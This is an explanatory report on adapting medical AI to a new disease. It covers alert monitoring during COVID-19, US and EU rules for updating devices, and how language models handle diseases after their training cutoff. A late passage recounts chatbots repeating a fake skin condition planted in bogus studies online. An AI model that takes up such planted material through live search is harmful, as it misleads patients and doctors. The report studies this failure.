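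Simple monitoring might have warned Michigan slightly earlier than its nurses' complaints did. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day in total, with a standard deviation of about 42 between weeks. In the week that began 14 days after the first case, the average was 1,042, nearly three standard deviations higher. That week ended at most seven days before Michigan paused its alerts. The share of patients with an alert had jumped a week earlier, but only because the hospitals had fewer patients, so whoever monitors the alerts needs both the count and the share. A single hospital might have to wait longer for a clear signal, because its counts vary more than the total for 24.

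The doctor in charge also needs daily counts of each label by ward and machine, and a regular sample of cases checked against laboratory results. Wrong labels that a doctor corrects in time are especially useful because they can reveal a problem before it hurts anyone, and ordinary reports of harm would miss them.

### What a US manufacturer can change without asking again

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Manufacturers must generally apply again before making a change that affects a product's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a manufacturer does not need to apply again for a change that follows a plan the FDA has already approved.

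The current guidance for AI products is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. The FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- the method for developing, testing and introducing it
- an assessment of its effects, including the risks

Under the December 2024 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the method has to cover data collection, retraining, testing and the release of the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If the new version fails one and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The test images should generally come from several sites that supplied no training images. Many of the COVID-19 models of 2020 lacked such test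 images.

A plan can cover better performance through retraining, new sources of the same kind of input, and some changes in use, such as tuning the program for a group of patients it already covers. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented products:

| Product | Change | Covered by the plan? | New application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retrain it to find more misplaced tubes | Yes | No |
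| The same program | Also report a collapsed lung | No | Yes |
| Program that analyses skin lesions | Accept photographs from more smartphones | Yes | No |
| The same program | Accept images from a heat-sensing camera | No | Yes |
| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain it for one group of patients, but with a different reference standard from the one in the plan | Only in part | Yes |

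The collapsed-lung example comes closest to adding a disease. The manufacturer used the same collection of images, and the new function was as accurate as the old one. The new function still needed a new application because it wasn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The example doesn't show whether the FDA would have accepted a plan that included it.

Two other rules make this very unlikely for a disease nobody has described yet. The planned changes must be specific enough to test, and they must stay within the product's intended use. They should generally also stay within its "indications for use", meaning the condition it diagnoses and the patients it is for. The FDA believes most changes to the indications would be hard to judge in advance. Adding COVID-19 to a classifier that names particular kinds of pneumonia would change the indications, and adding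 it to a program that only looks for tuberculosis might well count as a new intended use. The manufacturer would almost certainly have to apply again in both cases.

A separate 2024 FDA draft on medical devices in general supports the same conclusion. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA issues draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices*, changes that need new clinical data or add a new patient population are generally unsuitable for a plan. The FDA Group, a consultancy, also lists changes made to address safety issues as unsuitable, which could exclude an urgent correction to a program that mislabels a new disease. The FDA included the final version in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

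Tests for drug resistance in bacteria offer a partial precedent for planning a change whose content is still unknown. Laboratories classify bacteria as susceptible or resistant to a drug by comparing a measurement with a limit called a breakpoint, which experts sometimes revise. According to Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, manufacturers may use change control plans to update breakpoints. But a new disease requires adding a category, not just moving the boundary between existing ones.

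Manufacturers could still use a plan to improve existing answers during an outbreak. A program that reports consolidation could train on COVID-19 X-rays to find it more reliably. A classifier with the label "bacterial pneumonia" could use the same X-rays as counterexamples, so that it gives the label to fewer patients with the new disease. Neither change adds a category, so both could probably fit a plan that specified this kind of retraining. The ventilator example suggests, though, that the manufacturer may have to apply again if the plan names one laboratory test as the reference standard and doctors later adopt another. Diagnostic standards can change quickly in an outbreak, as the definition of a COVID-19 case did within weeks.

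### Emergency authorisation in 2020

The FDA can act faster in an emergency. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can authorise an unapproved product if the product may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisation. The FDA's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices* lists declarations for diagnostic tests on 4 February 2020, respirators on 2 March and other devices on 24 March.

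About seven weeks after the last of these, Medical Laboratory Observer's *FDA issues EUA for heart-dysfunction screening tool using machine learning* (2020) reported the authorisation of Eko's ELEFT. The program uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to assess whether the heart is pumping too little blood. Doctors usually check this with an ultrasound scan, but MedTech Dive reports that the FDA saw a need for another tool because such scans weren't always available or appropriate. Eko had trained the program on records of patients who had had both tests. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2023) describes ELEFT as an aid in screening for possible heart complications during the pandemic.

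Two other programs predicted how patients would fare. In July, Healio's *FDA authorizes platform that predicts COVID-19 complications* (2020) reported the manufacturer's claim that CLEWICU could identify several complications hours in advance. By October, the FDA had also authorized COViage for adults in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 (HospiMedica's *COVID-19 Machine-Learning Algorithm Secures FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2020)). COViage predicted which patients would need a breathing tube. Its maker's test was small for a program that influences intensive care. It included 197 patients at five US hospitals, and COViage did better than a standard warning score, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients*.

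None of the three added COVID-19 to a classifier's list of diagnoses. ELEFT measured something doctors already understood, and COViage started from a diagnosis someone else had made. These tasks are easier to justify quickly than adding a new category, because their correct answers don't depend on recognising the new disease in an image.

The COVID-19 route is closing. On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that the emergency no longer justifies these authorisations, and the FDA says those for devices will end on 26 December 2026. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) notes that manufacturers will then need approval through the standard routes. Emergency authorisations for a future disease would require a new declaration.

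### The rules in the European Union

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a manufacturer needs the notified body's approval to change an approved device in a way that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. Adding a disease category would normally require this approval. In an emergency, Article 59 lets a national authority allow an unassessed device in its own country if this serves public health.

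The AI Act also requires a new assessment when a manufacturer substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most AI in medical devices. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the EU's official explanation of how the AI Act and the MDR fit together. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a "substantial modification" under the AI Act is not automatically the same as a significant change under the MDR, so manufacturers have to check both. Retraining alone may trigger an assessment under each law, according to Emergo by UL (2025).

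Changes determined in advance are exempt if the manufacturer specified them clearly in the original technical documentation and the first assessment covered them. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that such changes shouldn't count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. This exemption resembles the American plan and has the same limitation, because nobody can clearly specify a category for an unknown disease.

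The AI Act's requirements for medical devices don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until then, the MDR governs these changes.

The start date also matters for products already in use. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*, written before the postponement, explains that the AI Act will apply to an older device if its design changes significantly on or after the start date. If that cut-off has moved with the start date, a manufacturer that adds a disease in September 2028 could bring its whole product under the AI Act for the first time. The rules may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical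 AI.

### Locked versions and faster updates

When a product is locked, the version in use is the one somebody tested. The evidence for locking mostly concerns problems with new versions. Roberts and colleagues found that none of the 2020 models they examined in detail was of potential clinical use. Retraining can also change how a network performs at an unfamiliar hospital or on an old disease that resembles the new one.

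But a locked program's performance can still change. The sepsis model's alerts rose sharply during the first wave because the patients changed, even though the model stayed the same. A test from 2018 measures how a program performs on patients like those of 2018.

This is good evidence that an old version can become unsuitable, but not that a quick replacement would do better. The accuracy of the extra alerts is unknown, and nobody seems to have measured how many patients a faster update would have helped.

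Part of the testing could be quick. If a model recognises all of 29 new confirmed cases, its sensitivity is probably at least 90%, because a model below that level would do so less than one time in twenty. If it misses one case, the testers need 46 to support the same conclusion. A group of hospitals with five confirmed cases a day could collect 46 in under ten days. They would also have to retest the model on every old disease, and the cases should come from hospitals that supplied no training images. Meanwhile, the new version can run in the background, with only the testers seeing its answers.

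The evidence supports restricting a program quickly and adding to it more slowly. A hospital can reverse a pause within minutes, though patients go without the program's help during the pause. A new category can lead to patients getting the wrong treatment, and going back to the old version doesn't undo that.

An update can also help patients who came before it. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will run earlier patients' data through an updated model, and whether they plan to tell people when the new result differs in a way that matters for their care. For a new disease, the natural patients to start with are those labeled "viral pneumonia" while the hospital was waiting for the update.

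## Language models whose training ended before the new kind appeared

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Patients and doctors now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, for medical questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* describes how language models differ from earlier medical classifiers. They take in and produce ordinary text, and the newest ones also accept images. Users can adapt them without retraining, by changing the prompt (the text the model receives) or connecting the model to outside documents.

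A language model has no fixed list of diagnoses, so it can write "pneumonia of unknown cause" or any other phrase a doctor might use. But its developers stop collecting training text at a date called the training cutoff. Unless someone supplies newer text, the model has no information about a disease that appeared after that date.

### Why an open label set isn't enough

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Its final layer computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The probability that the model writes a particular diagnosis is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

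P(diagnosis) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × ...

A language model with a cutoff at the end of 2019 could write "COVID-19" when given the notes of an early patient with the disease, but it practically never would. "Viral pneumonia" might consist of two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, which multiply to 36%. "COVID-19" might consist of three tokens with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.01, which multiply to one in 100 million.

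If a doctor pastes a health agency's bulletin about COVID-19 into the prompt, the model can immediately become far more likely to use the name, because language models learn in training to reuse names that appear earlier in the text. An ordinary classifier would need a new output and labelled examples to add the disease as a category.

The model can also write "pneumonia of unknown cause" without help, since all those words are in its training text. How readily it does so depends on how similar training texts ended. Textbook cases and exam questions nearly always end with a definite diagnosis, so training on them probably makes the model more likely to name one.

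### Knowledge thins out before the cutoff

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the current guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer knowledge appears less often in the training text because older guidelines have had more time to be cited.

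A disease named a few months before the cutoff could therefore be almost as unfamiliar to a model as one named afterwards. The gradual decline is less reassuring for diseases that appear after the cutoff. A 2025 guideline often rests on trials from earlier years, so a model can get it right without having trained on the guideline itself, but nothing published in 2018 helped a model as much with COVID-19.

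When the models chose a wrong answer, they usually chose the outdated one. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the two other wrong answers 2.9%. (The rest of its responses were "I don't know" or invalid.) The outdated recommendation therefore made up about 84% of its wrong choices, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, the share was about 63%.

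This is fairly good evidence that models fill gaps in their knowledge with old answers. But the outdated recommendation was once correct, so it may also have been the most plausible wrong option.

### Testing a model on a disease it has never read about

A more direct test would give a model cases of a disease that appeared after its training cutoff and ask for a diagnosis in its own words. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Researchers hold out diseases when they train X-ray classifiers, but doing this with a language model would mean removing every text that mentions the disease and repeating a very expensive training run.

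Researchers could test how a language model handles a new disease by using one whose training ended before the disease was named. Type 5 diabetes, named in 2025, is a possible test case, although an older model might recognise the condition under another name. The researchers should also include patients with similar, older diseases. Otherwise, a model that answered "unknown disease" every time would get a perfect score.

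Research on genetic diseases offers some indirect but mixed evidence. In these studies, a language model receives a patient's symptoms and ranks the genes that might be responsible. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* found that models tended to favour much-studied genes, which could push equally important but less familiar genes down the list. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* reports a time-based experiment with ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, in which the lack of original training data had no effect on performance.

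The two results may be compatible. Biologists often describe what a gene does long before anyone links it to a disease, so a model can have useful information about the gene without having read about the link. A new virus may have no such earlier literature.

### The "none of the other answers" experiment

Researchers have more often tested what a model does when the right answer is missing from a list. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) reports such an experiment, designed to test whether models reason through medical questions or match patterns from their training data.

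Researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct, original version | Correct, changed version | Fall, in percentage points |
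|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The scores of the other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell by 26 to 37 points, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each one fell. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They did much better than the others, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because the test had only 68 questions.

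Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest and should not make clinical decisions alone. The experiment supports the first point well, because the change should have made little difference if a model had worked out the answer before looking for it in the list.

It is weaker evidence about new diseases, because the missing answer was always in the model's training text. A model could work out the answer and choose "None of the other answers" because it wasn't listed. With a new disease, it would have to judge that every disease in its training text fits badly, which seems harder. Also, the correct answer to the question in the paper's published example is "Reassurance", which is advice for a patient and not a diagnosis.

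The format may also make the models look worse than they would in a clinic. If exam writers rarely make "none of the other answers" the correct option, training would teach a model to avoid it. Doctors using a chatbot also don't usually give it a list of wrong answers. The fall in accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would mislabel a new disease.

### Repetitions with newer models

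*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale, with 17 models and three sets of questions. The hardest questions came from JAMA Clinical Challenges, which describe complicated real cases and ask "What would you do next?" Guo and colleagues replaced the correct option with one of three ways to abstain and kept three wrong options. They told the models to choose "None of the Above" after ruling out the other options. Random guessing would score 25%.

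| Wording of the correct option | GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | About 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

GPT-4o, an older model, chose "None of the Above" about 30% of the time, and several smaller models chose it less often than random guessing would. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

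Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases and GPT-4o in fewer than 3%. Yet in the guideline test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4o chose that option for 37% of the questions, GPT-5 for 2.5% and GPT-4.1 for none. GPT-4o's tendency to abstain evidently depends on the questions and the wording of the options, so a hospital would have to measure it with its own prompts and cases.

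Some of the errors reported in *CLEAR* may not be real errors. The paper does not describe a clinician's check like the one that reduced Bedi's 100 questions to 68, so some of the remaining options may have been acceptable, especially when a question asks what to do next, since several actions can be reasonable.

The paper also argues that larger models have a bigger "humility deficit", defined as the gap between how often a model finds the right answer and how often it abstains when there isn't one. This measure penalizes models for answering ordinary questions accurately. A tiny model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% on both tests, so its deficit is zero. GPT-5.2 abstained correctly about twice as often as the random guesser but still has a large deficit, because it answers ordinary questions so well. The paper's discussion says that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate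 of all 17 models, but its results show that GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o and several others.

Most of the results above come from models that had to answer with a single token. When the models reasoned step by step first, the average abstention rate on the JAMA cases rose by only 2.4 percentage points. The success of the reasoning models in Bedi's experiment might suggest a larger benefit, but those models were trained to reason, while these were ordinary models prompted to do so.

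Two smaller tests in 2026 had similar results. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a substantial drop in accuracy when no option was correct. Only Med-Phi improved, in Polish but not in English, which the researchers suspect was a side effect of the test method. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) included 18 cases in which the true diagnosis wasn't among the options. When the researchers added "None of the above", one model chose it indiscriminately and the others never chose it. They warn against reading too much into 18 cases. A model that recognised a missing diagnosis 15% of the time would still score zero on that many cases about one time in twenty.

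Doctors usually ask for a diagnosis without listing options, and models do worse when asked this way, even about familiar diseases. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do without options.

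A list of possible diagnoses is where a model would most naturally flag a case that doesn't fit. TechTarget reports a study from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which language models gave the correct final diagnosis over 90% of the time when they had full information about a case, but failed to produce an appropriate list of alternatives more than 80% of the time. That list may be more useful than the final diagnosis early in an outbreak, before a laboratory test is available.

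### Putting a case definition in the prompt

Once doctors have defined a new disease, the quickest way to give a language model the definition is to put it in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so a hospital can make the change in minutes and reverse it just as fast. The model must then use the definition correctly, even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related problem. They collected 1,709 changes to medical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. They measured whether each answer reflected the change at all, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included the whole change.

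| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Even the best model left out or distorted part of the change in more than a fifth of its answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B and judged that 144 didn't include the whole change. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong.

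Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3.0% of its answers when the new guideline added a recommendation, but in 10.7% when the guideline changed the strength or certainty of an existing one. The lower rate for additions is encouraging, since a new disease is mostly an addition. But a new disease also changes the advice for old ones, because a doctor who would once have treated a patient for influenza may now need to test for something else first. When a new recommendation replaced an old one, 94.5% of the answers reflected the change but only 41.1% included all of it.

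Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that included the whole change stayed about the same. So the model more often failed by leaving out a condition, such as which patients the new advice applied to, than by relying on the old guidance.

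These results may not carry over exactly to case definitions. The prompts contained the old recommendation, so an answer that repeated it could have come from the prompt instead of from training. GPT-5 also extracted the changes from the guidelines and graded most of the answers, although the clinicians' review found a similar gap. Models included the whole change less often when the new recommendation was long, so a short case definition is probably safer than a pasted guideline.

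Defining a new disease in the prompt can also make the model use that label too often, as some COVID-19 symptom checkers did in 2020. The risk is greatest while the disease is rare, so the prompt should include how common it currently is and which laboratory test confirms it.

### Search and retrieval

Instead of relying on staff to update the prompt, a hospital can connect the model to a search tool. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system works as follows:

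1. It turns the question into a search query, or into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the documents that match best.
3. It adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the documents together.

Guan and colleagues gave two models access to two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, and repeated their guideline test. They also asked what the older versions of the guidelines had recommended.

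| Model | Search tools | Correct, current guideline | Correct, older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

GPT-5's baseline is 79.7% in this table and 70.7% in the main results, apparently because this table leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know". Search helped GPT-5 noticeably with one set of tools. The other changes for current guidelines were gains or losses of one to three points, which could be chance.

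Guan and colleagues examined a failure in which the system found the right guideline, but the model still answered wrongly after a second search added documents that conflicted with that guideline. Such conflicts are almost certain during an outbreak, because advice changes every few weeks and the old versions stay online. A hospital could reduce the problem by removing superseded documents from its collection and including each document's date in the prompt.

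Retrieval also fails if nobody suspects a new disease. A model that has diagnosed viral pneumonia may search for its treatment and find only established advice. Even a search on the patient's symptoms can miss a new bulletin about the disease. If 5,000 older papers match the symptoms equally well and the tool returns ten documents, the bulletin has about a 0.2% chance of being among them. The system could avoid this by checking a short list of recent public-health alerts for every patient, whatever the diagnosis.

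Before anyone has issued an alert, the warning has to come from patients' records. The review *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease* found only three papers on detecting emerging or unknown diseases from clinical text that met its criteria. One used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The researchers kept the topics from past records fixed and looked for new ones that differed from them. They evaluated the method on more than 28 million emergency visits to 53 hospitals in New York City. Such a system can detect when many patients describe the same odd combination of symptoms, which a language model that sees one patient at a time can't do.

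A model with access to new text can also treat a made-up disease as real. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania in March 2024 and uploaded two fake studies of it, which thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and the search service Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. The article attributes this to chatbots absorbing false material from the internet. Since training a new model usually takes months, at least some of the chatbots probably found the material through live search.

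Stricter filtering would help against hoaxes, but it could also exclude real diseases, because the first reports of a real disease also consist of a few recent, unreviewed papers about a condition that isn't in any textbook. When the article's author asked ChatGPT about bixonimania much later, it replied that it didn't recognise the word as a standard medical term. That was the right answer for a hoax, but a similar answer about COVID-19 in February 2020 would have been a bad one. Accepting new diseases only from health agencies would have blocked bixonimania and delayed COVID-19 only until the first official notice.

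### Editing stored facts

Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights to alter a particular fact. Many methods treat part of the network as a lookup table. A matrix W turns a key vector k, which represents the subject of a question, into a value vector v, which carries information about it. To replace the old value with a new one, v*, the simplest edit is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v*. But the edit also affects other questions. For another key q, the output changes by (v* − Wk) × (k · q)/(k · k). If q has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, the output for q shifts 80% as much as the output for k. An edit about type 5 diabetes could therefore alter the model's answers about type 1, because questions about the two probably have similar keys. Practical methods adjust the formula to limit such side effects.

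Editing also suits single facts better than whole diseases. A new disease has symptoms, tests, treatments and ways of spreading, and it changes how doctors should interpret the symptoms of other diseases. Zeng and colleagues point to studies of whether an edit carries over to related questions. In one, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to make consistent changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A hospital in an outbreak can also change the prompt without access to the model's weights, which editing requires.

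### Continued training

Developers can also train the model further on documents about the new disease, with the same next-token objective as before. This changes many weights, so in principle the model can learn how the symptoms, tests and treatments are related. It can also make the model lose much of what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting, so developers usually mix in older text to limit the loss.

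Models learn to repeat a document more easily than they learn to use it. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services that companies sold for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After training on new information, the models answered an average of 37% of new questions about it correctly. For updates to existing knowledge, such as changed medical guidelines, the average was 19%. Those models are now old, and the services may have improved.

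Continued training also takes longer than the other remedies, and the developer has to retest the model before release. By then, the advice in its training documents may already have changed. Continued training makes most sense once knowledge of the disease is no longer changing quickly, with retrieval used in the months before that.

### Adding a class to an image-text model by typing its name

Some image classifiers can also take on a new category without retraining. An image-text model has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers train both on captioned pictures, so that a picture's vector is more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other pictures' captions. To classify an X-ray, the user types a description of each category. The program compares the X-ray's vector with the vector of each description, multiplies the similarities by a constant, and applies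 softmax.

Suppose the constant is 100 and the list has two entries. An X-ray has a similarity of 0.29 to "viral pneumonia" and 0.26 to "normal", so viral pneumonia gets a probability of 95%. The user then adds "COVID-19", which has a similarity of 0.28.

| Description | Similarity | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral pneumonia | 0.29 | 95% | 71% |
| COVID-19 | 0.28 | Not listed | 26% |
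| Normal | 0.26 | 5% | 4% |

The new category can be used at once, but how well it works depends on the training captions. If the captions date from before 2020, none of them contains "COVID-19", and the similarity of 0.28 reflects how the text encoder happens to represent an unfamiliar string of letters and digits. A description such as "cloudy areas in both lungs, mainly towards the edges" is a better choice, because its words occurred with X-rays in training. But that description also fits other viral pneumonias, so the program would still confuse them with COVID-19.

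Radford and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, the best-known model of this type, on 400 million pictures with captions. It could classify many kinds of photographs from typed names alone, but it reached only 88% accuracy on handwritten digits, less than a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels of labelled digits. The researchers searched the training data and found almost no pictures that resembled the digits, although the words for digits are very common.

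Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found the same dependence across 34 image-text models. Accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly equal amount each time its number of appearances in the training data grew tenfold. A disease that emerged after training does not appear in that data, and adding a few hundred early cases would raise accuracy on it only a little. A hospital that has those cases can usually do better by averaging their image features into a class mean than by typing the disease's name.
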